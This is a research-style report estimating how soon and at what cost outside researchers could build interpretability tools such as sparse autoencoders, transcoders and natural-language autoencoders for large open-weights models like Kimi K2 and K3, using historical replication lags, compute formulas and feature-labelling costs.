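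The measured lag also depends on the starting date. Suppose a closed model scores 150 on 1 January, its successor scores 155 on 1 March, and an open model scores 150 on 1 May. Raschka counts from the first day a closed model reached 150, which gives a lag of four months. Epoch AI's 2026 method counts from the last day the best closed model was no better than the open one, which gives two months. This method also treats close scores as ties. When Epoch AI required the open model to score strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

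Open models are further behind on some specific skills. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open model for cybersecurity in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, with a score of 160. GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 162 in April, so GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a benchmark about assembling IKEA furniture from photos.

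The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the cyber gap earlier in 2026 and thought it was shrinking. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched one from nearly seven months earlier. Open models released from January to September 2025 had lagged by 6 to 10 months. But AISI noted that two closed models had made unusually large jumps in April 2026, and said its result did not predict whether open models would repeat them. GLM-5.3 still scored below both in October, which may be why Epoch AI's later figure is at the high end of AISI's range.

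The gap between open and closed models is largest on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see. In the comparison that put DeepSeek R1 4.3 months behind o1-preview, open models in 2026 trailed by 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 on public ones, probably because open developers train harder for the public tests. Some of the difference could be measurement error, because people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower an open model's score.

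Sources also disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides recent history into three eras and argues that open models take half as long to catch up in each new one. They took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1 and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5. The second figure depends on choosing Opus 4.5 to represent its era. GPT-5.2 scored higher on the same tests, and open models needed six months to pass it. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the historical gap at 6 to 18 months and predicts that it will grow, partly because closed labs are training on specialised work that is mostly absent from the public web. Because the evidence is mixed, a constant gap of three to seven months is a safer assumption than a trend in either direction.

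These figures measure gaps in model capability, not lags in methods, so using one as a base rate for interpretability tools would be a mistake. A better open model doesn't come with better SAEs. The capability gap still delays anyone who wants to repeat a lab's audit on an equally capable open model. If that model arrives four months after the closed one and its tools take another six, the audit starts ten months after the closed model's release, even if the lab published its methods immediately. The result-parity question avoids this delay because it specifies a model's size rather than its capability.

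### Why unreleased models make the gap look smaller

All these measurements start when a closed model becomes public, but the lab has usually had it for some time. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They estimate that about 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026. A lab may also never release its best model, in which case Epoch AI has no public scores to include.

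Adding this whole delay to the public lag would overcorrect, because open developers also need time between training and release. The amount to add is the difference between the two delays. DeepSeek released R1 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. If OpenAI had finished its model 114 days before release and DeepSeek had finished R1 30 days before (both figures are invented for illustration), the real lag would have been 130 + 114 − 30 = 214 days, or about seven months.

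Interpretability tools, like models, can be in use inside a lab before they are made public. Anthropic used NLAs for three to six months before publishing them, which is about as long as the equivalent delay for models. A base rate measured from publication should therefore be applied to a question that is also measured from publication, such as method parity.

### Ten techniques and what the labs disclosed

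The following cases are closer to the method lag because each starts when a lab announced a particular technique. Each ends when outsiders could get a roughly equal open version. For techniques published with code, the table also shows when people could get the full-sized version.

| Technique | Announced | What the lab published then | Open version | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Published with code** | | | | |
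| GPT-2 (text) | 14 February 2019 | Paper, smallest model, code to run it | Same day; full-sized copy on 22 August 2019 | 0; full size 6 |
| CLIP (matching images to text) | 5 January 2021 | Paper, two smaller models, code to run them | Same day; best version in April 2022 | 0; full size 15 |
| Whisper (speech recognition) | 21 September 2022 | Paper, all model sizes, code to run them | Same day | 0; full size 0 |
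| **Published without code** | | | | |
| GPT-3 (text) | 28 May 2020 | Paper | OPT-175B, 3 May 2022 | 23 |
| InstructGPT (instruction tuning from human feedback) | 27 January 2022 | Paper | Llama 2-Chat, 18 July 2023 | 18 |
| DALL-E 2 (images) | 6 April 2022 | Paper | Stable Diffusion, 22 August 2022 | 4.5 |
| AlphaFold 3 (protein structures) | 8 May 2024 | Paper with pseudocode, limited web service | Boltz-1, 17 November 2024 | 6 |
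| **Method kept secret** | | | | |
| AlphaFold 2 (protein structures) | 30 November 2020 | Results and a brief outline | RoseTTAFold, mid-2021 | 7 |
| GPT-4 (text) | 14 March 2023 | Results and paid access | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 14 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 12 September 2024 | Results and paid access | DeepSeek R1, 20 January 2025 | 4.3 |

The median lag is zero for techniques published with code, 12 months for those published without code and 7 months for those whose method stayed secret.

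Several end dates are open to dispute. Stable Diffusion matched DALL-E 2 as a product, but it used latent diffusion, a different method that academics had published before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. Kakao Brain's Karlo, an open model that used OpenAI's design, appeared in December 2022, eight months after DALL-E 2. For AlphaFold 3, Chai Discovery released a model in September 2024, before Boltz-1, but Boltz-1 came with its training code and a licence for any use. StableVicuna, a chatbot trained with human feedback, preceded Llama 2-Chat by about three months. Changing any one of these choices moves the 12-month median by little more than a month.

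It is harder to date when open language models caught up. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V2 as catching GPT-4 because their scores, 125 and 126, are too close to separate. Cloutier and colleagues used four benchmarks from that period and found that no open model caught even the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, two months after DeepSeek-V2 came out. They also give a later date for matching o1. On their tests, the first R1 was 12 points behind o1, and the updated version of May 2025 closed the gap after 8.5 months. Using that date would raise the median for secret methods from 7 months to 8.5.

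### What explains the different lags

Of the two groups without code, secret methods have the shorter median time to being copied. This doesn't show that secrecy makes copying faster, because the groups are tiny and other differences between the cases matter more.

None of the four techniques published without code took close to the median of 12 months to copy. DALL-E 2 and AlphaFold 3 took about five months on average, while GPT-3 and InstructGPT took about twenty. The quick copies were fairly cheap to make and had an open predecessor to build on. Stable Diffusion, the copy of DALL-E 2, grew out of latent diffusion, and Stability AI's founder said it cost about $600,000 to train. Teams copying AlphaFold 3 could start from the code for AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind had released in 2021.

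The slow copies took longer because they required something expensive, which for GPT-3 was mostly compute. InstructGPT's method was less demanding, but outsiders needed a strong open base model and many human judgements to use it. Meta, for example, collected more than a million comparisons between answers for Llama 2-Chat. A forecaster who knows whether a new tool has an open predecessor and what it costs should use a base rate of five or twenty months, and keep twelve months for cases where neither is known.

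Techniques published with code also took longer to reproduce at full size, with a median lag of six months for the full-sized version and zero for the first version. Anyone could use a small version of GPT-2 on the first day, but it took six months for two recent Brown University graduates to make a full-sized copy, using about $50,000 of donated cloud computing. OpenAI itself released the best version of CLIP 15 months after the paper.

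### Where interpretability fits

Anthropic released both of its recent tools, NLAs and the Jacobian lens, with code and trained versions for open models. As long as this policy lasts, zero is a sensible base rate for the method lag, as it is for earlier techniques published with code. If a lab describes a new tool without releasing code, the lag depends on the tool. It should be about five months or less for a tool that needs little compute and resembles an existing one.

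GPT-2 and GPT-3 are better comparisons than CLIP for large open-weights models. OpenAI could end the wait for CLIP by uploading a file, but no closed lab can do the same for Kimi K3, which needs newly trained tools. A copy of GPT-2 that two people could make on donated computing took 6 months, while a copy of GPT-3 that needed a company like Meta took 23. Large SAEs fall between them, at almost 8 months for a 70-billion-parameter model and about 11 for DeepSeek R1.

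One reason tools may spread faster than these models did is that they can take less time to train. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a developer who instantly understood a rival's new method would still need to train a new model, which might take three months. Interpretability tools for a small model need far less time; a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B took 17 hours.

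Base rates from earlier techniques apply least well to secret methods. Outsiders didn't know how OpenAI had trained o1, but they could see what it did. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has shown that something is possible, others put real effort into it. Several labs followed o1 within months, and a small academic team came close to matching AlphaFold 2 within seven months. If a lab is quietly using a probe to catch deception, outsiders have no results showing that the work is worth doing. The 7-month median is therefore weak evidence about unpublished interpretability tools, and the method-parity question sensibly excludes them.

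### Failures that left no record

All ten techniques in the table were eventually matched. This is suspicious because, as with the interpretability tools, it is easy to leave out a method that nobody managed to copy.

Cottier recorded one failed attempt to replicate GPT-3. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group using computing that a cloud company donated, ended up with GPT-NeoX-20B, a model about one-ninth the size. Rethink Priorities found only one other explicit attempt, Meta's, which succeeded, so half of the known attempts failed. EleutherAI's failure doesn't change GPT-3's lag, which ends with the first success, but it suggests that the lag would have been much longer if Meta had lost interest.

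The table leaves out techniques that were never copied, which could make the medians much too low. The seven techniques published without code or kept secret have a median lag of 7 months. If three similar techniques were never copied, adding them with their lags still running would raise that median to 16 months. Three is a guess, but a plausible one, so there is good reason to treat the medians above as lower limits.

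### Whether anyone wants the copy

Another objection is that money and fame drove these cases. A company that matched GPT-4 or DALL-E 2 could expect users, investors and headlines, while an SAE for Kimi K3 would interest a few hundred researchers. Rethink Priorities ranks publicity as the factor that most sped up the copying of GPT-3, so tools in lower demand should be copied more slowly.

This objection holds for expensive tools, which need a sponsor. French research agencies, for example, provided €3 million of computing for BLOOM. The objection is much weaker for cheap tools, because a volunteer with a consumer GPU doesn't need a business case to build them.

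Demand also encourages developers to build more than it encourages them to publish. Cottier counted nine models similar to GPT-3 built before OPT-175B, and none had widely available weights. Companies that could profit from such a model had good reasons to keep its weights private. According to Interconnects, very few businesses have a financial reason to build open models even now, and most of those that build them do so for influence, on principle or out of generosity. Goodfire's unpublished SAE for Kimi K2 Thinking fits this pattern. If interpretability becomes more commercially valuable, outsiders may build tools for large models sooner but publish fewer of them.

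### Copying from outputs

Developers of language models can ask a rival's model millions of questions and train their own on the answers, a shortcut that makers of interpretability tools lack. This practice, loosely called distillation, needs surprisingly little text. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek R1, and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers scored 72.6 per cent on a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1 itself.

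Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation lets a developer reach similar ability with several times less compute. This helps explain how open developers stay within months of labs that spend far more. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined.

Outsiders can't distil a closed lab's SAE in this way. The lab doesn't sell access to it, and its output would describe activations that outsiders can't see because they can't run the model. Distillation may have helped with the copies of GPT-4 and o1, though OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users. If we remove both cases, the median stays at 7 months, but it rests on the only secret method left, AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures.

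This objection applies less to the techniques published without code. Meta trained OPT-175B on ordinary text and Llama 2-Chat largely on its own human feedback. Stable Diffusion was trained on images from the web, and Boltz-1 mainly on public protein structures. The lags for these techniques should therefore get more weight than the short lags for GPT-4 and o1.

Closed models can't supply the tools, but they can still help outsiders build them. Anyone can pay a closed model to write the summaries for an NLA's warm start or the descriptions of an SAE's features. Coding agents can do much of the engineering that Cottier identified as the second obstacle to copying GPT-3. Meta's team had no such help in 2022, so 23 months is probably too long an estimate for a task today that needs the same skill and costs the same.

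## Estimating the compute and software needed

Replicating GPT-3 took 23 months mainly because few groups could pay for it. Interpretability tools for a trillion-parameter model are much cheaper. The computing for a basic set of tools costs a few thousand dollars, and even a demanding set should cost only a few hundred thousand. Getting the data out of the model and storing it are harder problems.

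### Three formulas

Most of the cost comes from running the model, training a dictionary on its activations, and storing the activations in between.

operations to collect activations = 2 × active parameters × tokens

operations to train one SAE = 12 × hidden size × dictionary width × tokens

bytes stored = tokens × hidden size × bytes per number × layers

An operation is one multiplication or addition, the hidden size is the length of an activation, and the dictionary width is the number of features. The first formula has a 2 because, for each token, the model does two operations per weight: it multiplies the weight by an input value and adds the result to a total. Only active parameters count, because a mixture-of-experts model uses just a few of its many alternative sub-networks, called experts, on any token.

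The factor of 12 comes from the SAE's two matrices, the encoder and the decoder, which each have hidden size × width weights. For each token, applying a weight takes 2 operations and computing its gradient takes about 4 more, so the two matrices together take about 12 × hidden size × width operations. A transcoder takes the same compute because it also has one encoder matrix and one decoder matrix. The formula gives an upper limit for both, since most feature values are zero and specialised code can skip them.

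A published timing supports the factor of 12 in the formula. Lieberum and colleagues processed a batch of 4,096 activations for an SAE with 131,000 features in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. They calculated that this used 50.8 per cent of the chips' maximum speed. For Gemma 2 9B, which has a hidden size of 3,584, the formula gives about 52 per cent.

### A billion tokens through Kimi K2

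Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Base* lists a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, along with 61 layers and a hidden size of 7,168. A dictionary 16 times as wide as the hidden size has 114,688 features. For one billion tokens, the formulas give

- collecting activations: 2 × 32 billion × 1 billion = 6.4 × 10¹⁹ operations
- training one SAE: 12 × 7,168 × 114,688 × 1 billion = 9.9 × 10¹⁸ operations
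- storing one layer at 2 bytes per number: 1 billion × 7,168 × 2 = 14 terabytes

A single run of the model produces the activations for every layer, so the first requirement stays the same however many layers the researcher wants. The other two grow with each layer. Running the model takes over six times as many operations as training an SAE for one layer, but fewer than training SAEs for seven. Training SAEs for all 61 layers takes about nine times as many operations as running the model.

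Measured speeds are a safer basis than the chip's advertised maximum for converting operations into GPU-hours. Goodfire collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking at 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs, or 159 GPU-hours per billion tokens. If those GPUs were Nvidia H100s, they ran at about 11 per cent of their maximum speed. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* reports training timings for SAEs of several widths on one H100, and the timing for 262,144 features works out at about 23 per cent of the maximum.

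The dollar figures below assume $3 per GPU-hour.

| | One layer | All 61 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | 159 GPU-hours | 159 GPU-hours |
| Training SAEs | 12 GPU-hours | 715 GPU-hours |
| Total computing | 171 GPU-hours, $510 | 874 GPU-hours, $2,600 |
| Storage | 14 TB | 875 TB |

The all-layer column's estimate for running the model is optimistic, because saving all 61 layers at Goodfire's speed would require each machine to write about 12 gigabytes per second, which few disks can sustain.

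Storage can also become the biggest expense. At $20 per terabyte per month, renting 875 terabytes costs about $580 a day, which adds up to more than the computing cost after five days. But Lieberum and colleagues found that at Google, keeping activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. Keeping them makes sense for a company that has its own drives and wants to retrain SAEs repeatedly. A group renting everything should probably process a few layers at a time and delete the data afterwards. Processing four layers at a time would reduce the storage needed to 57 terabytes but require 16 runs of the model, raising the computing cost to about $9,800.

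### Checking the estimate against real projects

Goodfire's run is the closest comparison, since it used a version of the same model. It collected activations for 3 billion tokens from one layer, using ten machines for six hours, or 480 GPU-hours. The storage formula gives 43 terabytes, which is close to the 33 or so that Goodfire reports after compression.

Three billion tokens is about half of English Wikipedia. Goodfire says that tens of millions of tokens can be enough for a small model's SAE, but that K2 Thinking needs billions because a larger model represents more concepts and finer distinctions. Goodfire describes even its K2 Thinking run as an initial pass, so one billion tokens is a low estimate.

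Gemma Scope used over 20 per cent of GPT-3's training compute, or about 6 × 10²² operations. That is nearly a hundred times the estimate for all 61 layers of K2, although the Gemma models are much smaller. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three places in most layers rather than one, used 4 to 16 billion tokens for each, and made several versions with different sparsity. The release contains more than 2,000 SAEs, counting each version separately, or about five for each combination of place and width. Applying the training formula to every combination and multiplying by five gives 17 to 19 per cent of GPT-3's compute, slightly below the reported figure. Running the Gemma models accounts for less than 2 per cent of the total.

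Gemma Scope would have taken about 75,000 GPU-hours and cost $220,000 on H100s at the speed assumed above. Training five versions of an SAE for each layer of K2 on 8 billion tokens would cost about $90,000.

Gemma Scope's storage also matches the formula. It took up about 20 pebibytes (22,500 terabytes), mostly because Gemma Scope used 4 bytes per number, three places per layer and at least eight times as many tokens as the K2 estimate.

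Google DeepMind's announcement of Gemma Scope 2 reported about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters. Counting one place per layer, the five Gemma 3 models produce about 646,000 activation values per token in total. At three places per layer and 4 bytes per value, 110 petabytes corresponds to about 14 billion tokens. That is within the range of training tokens for the first Gemma Scope, whose training methods Google DeepMind says it largely kept. The trillion-parameter figure is probably an understatement, because Google DeepMind's list implies 20 dictionaries for every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model, and those alone would have nearly 2 trillion parameters if it trained every combination.

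### Paying for quality

An SAE trained within these estimates may not be good enough. The coverage-parity question requires SAEs and transcoders to explain at least 80 per cent of the variance, and reaching that level on a large model could cost much more than $2,600.

The best guide is *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2025), OpenAI's paper on the GPT-4 SAEs. It fits the lowest error for a given amount of computing with

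L = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

Here L is roughly the share of variance left unexplained, and C is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Because the exponent is small, L falls slowly as compute grows. Increasing compute a hundredfold, from a ten-millionth of GPT-4's to a hundred-thousandth, reduces L only from 0.31 to 0.24.

Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Training the one-layer SAE above would take about 3 millionths as many. If GPT-4's curve applied to K2, the SAE would explain about 75 per cent of the variance and fail the test. Reaching 80 per cent would take nearly a hundred times more training and cost about $3,400 per layer, or $210,000 for all 61 layers.

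This estimate extrapolates beyond the range OpenAI plotted, and from one model to another with a different design, so the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower. Allowing more features to be active at once would also reduce the error, but it would make the SAE somewhat harder to read. Even so, $210,000 is a more cautious budget than $2,600.

Training at lower precision can reduce the cost. Chanind-goodfire found that storing the weights in 16 bits and the optimiser's running averages, which guide each training step, in 8 bits cut memory use by 55 per cent and made training 1.4 times faster. This made it possible to train a million-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B on one H100 that also held the model. An SAE for K2 with 114,688 features would have a third as many parameters, so one GPU could train it once somebody had collected the activations.

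On a standard set of 113 classification tasks, the lower-precision SAEs did about as well as full-precision ones, but they reconstructed rare, unusually large activations 23 times worse. Rounding the optimiser's numbers up or down at random, instead of to the nearest value, reduced this to about twice as bad and added only 1.6 per cent to the training time. Chanind-goodfire measured quality only up to 524,288 features, so the million-feature run shows that training at that size is possible, but the quality of the result is unknown.

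### What each kind of tool would cost for K2

The methods need very different amounts of compute. The probe estimate in this table assumes nine properties, each with 200 example texts of 500 tokens. The transcoder estimates use one billion tokens and leave out any extra training that meeting the 80 per cent standard might require.

| Tool | GPU-hours for K2 | Cost | Reported costs elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
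| Linear probes | 0.14 | Under $1 | |
| SAE, one layer | 171 | $510 | K2 Thinking: 480 GPU-hours for collection alone |
| Transcoders, every layer | 874 | $2,600 | Gemma Scope, mostly SAEs: equal to about 75,000 H100-hours |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 11,600 | $35,000 | Llama 3.2 1B: 136 H100-hours |
| NLA, one layer | At least 680 | At least $2,000 | Gemma 3 27B: 576 H100-hours; Qwen3.6 27B: about 440 B200-hours |

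Loading the model would take longer than collecting the activations for the probes. Their real cost is in the labelled examples.

Training transcoders for every layer takes about twice the storage of training SAEs, or 1,750 terabytes, because it requires both the input and the output of each MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each layer's features also need a separate decoder for that layer and every later one, so 61 layers need 1,891 decoders. The full transcoder would have 1.6 trillion parameters, more than K2.

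Google DeepMind ran into this with much smaller models. It reports that the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. The number of operations would too, but code that skips inactive features made it grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers. Starting from finished single-layer tools also shortened training. DeepMind still had to split the decoders over many chips, and it trained cross-layer transcoders only for the Gemma 3 models with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the larger models, it trained multi-layer tools that cover only four layers. Outsiders don't need to solve this problem for the coverage-parity question to resolve Yes, because ordinary transcoders count.

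### Training an NLA on a very large model

An NLA is the hardest to budget for because it requires training two copies of the target model, one of them truncated. According to kitft, the released pair for Llama 3.3 70B has a verbaliser with 71 billion parameters and a reconstructor with 47 billion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100s and raised the fraction of variance explained (FVE) from 0.38 to 0.71. They warn that the whole process may be prohibitively expensive at frontier scale.

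K2 has only slightly more active parameters than Gemma 3 27B, so it needs slightly more operations per token. Scaling up the Gemma figure gives 680 GPU-hours. This estimate leaves out the warm start and assumes that a mixture-of-experts model trains as efficiently as a dense one, which is unlikely.

Memory is a bigger obstacle than the number of operations, because inactive experts still have to be stored. Ordinary training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimiser state. For K2's verbaliser and a reconstructor two-thirds as large, that comes to 27 terabytes, or the memory of more than 330 H100s.

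The usual way around this is LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them. The frozen weights of both copies would fit on 21 H100s at one byte each, though training needs additional memory. *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, by the Hugging Face user ceselder, shows that LoRA can work for NLAs. On six B200 chips, each step of reinforcement learning took about 440 seconds, so 600 steps took three days. They raised the FVE from 0.53 to about 0.78. About 80 per cent of the gain came in the first 100 steps, which needed only 73 B200-hours, so a group with little money could stop early. However, FVE scores from different models aren't comparable, and a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more useful explanations. Ceselder guesses that the version from step 300 is the most useful.

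Anthropic's code release includes training notes for the three stages: generating data, the warm start and reinforcement learning. The notes list eight H100s as an example of the hardware needed for the last stage. The paper's appendix covers details that could save an outside team several failed runs. The verbaliser is sensitive to how strongly the activation is scaled up before it is inserted, and a good starting value is the 75th percentile of activation sizes at that layer. A learned adjustment seems to work slightly better than a fixed one. The researchers also suggest dropping the logarithm they had applied to the reward. Training without it was slower but produced better-written explanations at the same FVE.

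Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer transcripts. The compute needed could fall, since *NLA explanations can be shortened without harming* reports that penalising length produced shorter explanations, which were still getting shorter when training stopped after 250 steps. For activation oracles, which answer questions about an activation, Anthropic's researchers found that a simpler first stage of training was often as good as starting from an NLA and took less compute. But the coverage question requires an NLA, which an oracle can't replace.

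### The bill for Kimi K3

The model card *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, and 93 layers. The hidden size is the same as K2's, so training a dictionary for one layer takes no more compute than it did for K2. Running the model takes about three times as much compute as running K2.

At one billion tokens, transcoders for every layer would take about 1,600 GPU-hours, three SAEs another 35, and an NLA about 2,200 if its compute grows with the number of active parameters. These and some probes are all the tools in the coverage-parity question, and together they would cost about $12,000. If the 80 per cent standard requires a hundred times more dictionary training, and ten times more tokens to train on, the total rises to about $360,000. Salaries and failed runs would add to either figure, but both are far below the $6 million Meta spent on compute for OPT-175B.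 A funded company, or a university with a good cluster, could afford to build these tools for Kimi K3.

Cost is therefore only a small part of why tools for the largest models take so long to appear. It matters more for volunteers, who can't easily spend $12,000, and for anyone trying to keep up with several new models a year.

### Getting activations out of an inference engine

On a small model, a researcher can attach a few lines of code, called a hook, to any layer and save its activations. This is much too slow for K2. At 100 tokens per second, processing 3 billion tokens would take about a year.

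Goodfire reached a useful speed with SGLang, an inference engine (software for serving a model to many users at once). Such engines are fast partly because they rearrange the work, which makes activations hard to collect. SGLang joins tokens from unrelated requests into one long list and cuts long prompts into pieces that it processes separately. Saving only the activations would therefore leave no record of which text each came from. SGLang can also replay a pre-recorded sequence of GPU instructions, which makes it difficult to save activations only when they are wanted.

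Goodfire modified SGLang to copy each activation into a spare area of GPU memory, so the model could keep running without waiting for the disk. Separate processes then moved the data off the GPU, regrouped it by original text and recorded each token's position. The team simplified the work by preparing all the text in advance. The model didn't have to generate any text, so the team could do without the pre-recorded instructions.

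K2 Thinking was also split over eight GPUs, each holding a slice of every layer. Code that saves activations at the wrong moment gets eight partial results or eight copies of the same result. Goodfire saved the activations just after the GPUs had combined their results.

This approach works for SAEs, transcoders and probes, which only need the model to run forwards. Attribution graphs and Jacobian lenses also need gradients, which inference engines aren't built to calculate, so for these the model has to run in slower training software.

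### Compressed weights, experts and new kinds of attention

Large open-weights models increasingly come with compressed weights. SemiAnalysis lists 4-bit weights for Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI trained to tolerate the compression. The weights still take up 1.4 terabytes, more than twice the memory of a machine with eight H100s, so the model needs at least three such machines. Researchers can collect activations from the compressed weights, since users run the same weights, but training on top of them is much harder.

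Patronus AI's *Getting GLM-5.2 NVFP4 Post-Training Off the Ground* describes the problems the company had when it used reinforcement learning to teach GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights, to play a level of Super Mario Bros. The company trained LoRA matrices rather than the model itself, as an outside group would probably do for an NLA. At first, even the compressed model didn't fit in the available memory. Then the software loaded the same block of experts on every GPU without warning. The hardest fault to diagnose was a collapse in the reward during training. An NLA needs the same kind of training on two models at once, so it is probably the part of a full tool set most likely to arrive late.

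Experts cause a separate problem for transcoders, which have to reproduce the output of every expert in a layer. K2 has 384 experts in nearly every layer and sends each token to eight of them, plus one that all tokens share. If the tokens are spread evenly, each of the 384 receives only about 2 per cent of them, or 21 million out of a billion. Together the 384 have about 786,000 neurons per layer, nearly seven times the number of features in the dictionary, and a dictionary that wide would take about seven times as much compute to train. Researchers could hold the choice of experts fixed when they draw an attribution graph, as they already do with attention, but the graph couldn't then explain why those experts were chosen.

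Attribution graphs are even harder to build for the newest models. According to Raschka, most of Kimi K3's layers use a form of attention that needs less compute, and the model also has "attention residuals", which link layers using weights that the model calculates as it runs. Standard attribution graphs rely on each layer adding its result to a running total, so researchers would have to adapt the method before they could trust its graphs of K3. DeepSeek V4 widens this running total, so even someone training an SAE has to decide which part of it to read.

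NLAs and SAEs are less affected because they work on activations regardless of how the model computed them. For example, Ceselder's NLA works on a model where 48 of the 64 layers use a newer form of attention.

### What the libraries can handle

Free software solves most of these problems for small models and some of them for large ones. TransformerLens, created by Neel Nanda, gives different models the same labelled points for reading and changing activations, and is most convenient for models that fit on one machine. nnsight, from a group at Northeastern University, works with a model's existing code, so researchers don't have to rewrite each new design. Its developers run a remote service that has let researchers examine Llama 3.1 405B without owning the hardware.

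SAELens trains and loads sparse autoencoders. Chanind-goodfire used it for the million-feature run, but on a model with about 2 billion parameters. SAELens could train the dictionary for K2 after other software collects the activations.

For the largest models, the options are modified inference engines. Neuronpedia's interp-engine has worked with DeepSeek V4-Flash, which has about 280 billion parameters, and Goodfire's version of SGLang has worked with K2 Thinking, which has a trillion. Kimi K3 is nearly three times as large as K2 Thinking.

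## Estimating the labelled data needed

Training an SAE for Kimi K3 would produce more than 100,000 numbered directions per layer, and somebody would still have to work out what each one means. That takes labels, which interpretability tools need in three forms:

- names for features, such as "French text"
- examples for probes, which are texts with a property and texts without it
- known answers, which are cases where people already know what the model is doing and can check an explanation against it

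Language models can write and test names for about a tenth of a cent each. Examples are also cheap if the property is a topic, but examples of a model deceiving someone, or recognising a test without mentioning it, are scarce, and closed labs hold many of the best ones.

### How a feature gets its name

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents an open pipeline for naming features. The pipeline runs 10 million tokens of web text through the model and records where each feature is active. For each feature, Llama 3.1 70B then gets 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked, and writes a short description of what they have in common. Finally, a language model acting as a judge uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in new passages.

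A description based only on the passages that activate a feature most strongly is precise but misses weaker uses, while one based on passages from the whole range of activations can be too vague. Rare features are another problem. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, about 15 per cent were never active in the 10 million tokens.

There are several ways to score a description. In detection, the judge predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it checks whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the description. In simulation, it predicts how strongly the feature activates at every token.

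A detection score depends heavily on which inactive passages are chosen. Suppose a feature responds to French, but its description is "a European language other than English". The judge is given 100 active passages and 100 random inactive ones, three of them in Spanish or German. It classifies all the active passages and 97 of the inactive ones correctly, so the wrong description scores 98.5 per cent. If all the inactive passages were in Spanish or German, the score would be 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

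*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a harder test of this kind. For each feature, it adds as many as 50 passages in which that feature is inactive but one with a similar direction is active. Two open models, Qwen2.5 32B and Mistral Small 24B, write the feature descriptions, and each tests the other's.

### What a million names cost

In 2024, Paulo and colleagues put the cost of describing one million features at $200. This looks low, because the passages alone come to 1.28 billion tokens, which would cost about $440 at the price per token implied by their scoring costs.

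Scoring took more computing than describing, since detection with 100 passages used about 17,000 tokens per feature. Detection on a million features cost $5,880 with Llama 3.1 70B and $55,000 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Prices have since fallen. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) gives costs for a cheap 2026 scorer that work out at $580 per million features for detection and $9,310 for simulation. Describing a million features and scoring them by detection should therefore cost about $1,000 today, even if the price of describing hasn't fallen.

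Stricter checks cost far more. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested features of Boltz-1, an open protein model, with an intruder test, in which a judge picks out the example that doesn't belong. Each trial was a separate request to Anthropic's service, and judging 2,048 features would cost about $420, or $205,000 per million features. Judging only features that recur in independently trained dictionaries would reduce this to about $21,000 per million. But in a sample of 141 features, that shortcut found only about 9 interpretable ones instead of 17, and it requires training the extra dictionaries.

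The coverage-parity question requires SAEs with described features for three layers. For Kimi K3, at the dictionary size assumed for K2, that means about 344,000 features. Describing them would cost about $340 at the cheap rate, which applies here because the question doesn't require the descriptions to pass any test. At the strict rate, it would cost about $70,000.

### How good the names are

Paulo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between descriptions' fuzzing scores and human ratings. Descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as those by Llama, and both were similar to human ones. A more expensive describer might therefore not help much.

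Chen found a flaw in the fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia stores for GPT-2. The software had marked an average of 3.6 tokens in the wrong examples and 1.9 in the right ones. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in the wrong examples, scored 96.9 per cent without using the description, while the language models that used it scored 83.8 per cent.

A high score alone is poor evidence for a description, since a rule that doesn't use the description can score even higher. This doesn't prove that the models were exploiting the flaw. When Chen matched the marks in the two groups, the counting rule fell to chance, but Llama 3.1 70B scored almost exactly the same as before. Chen also didn't show that published rankings of features were wrong.

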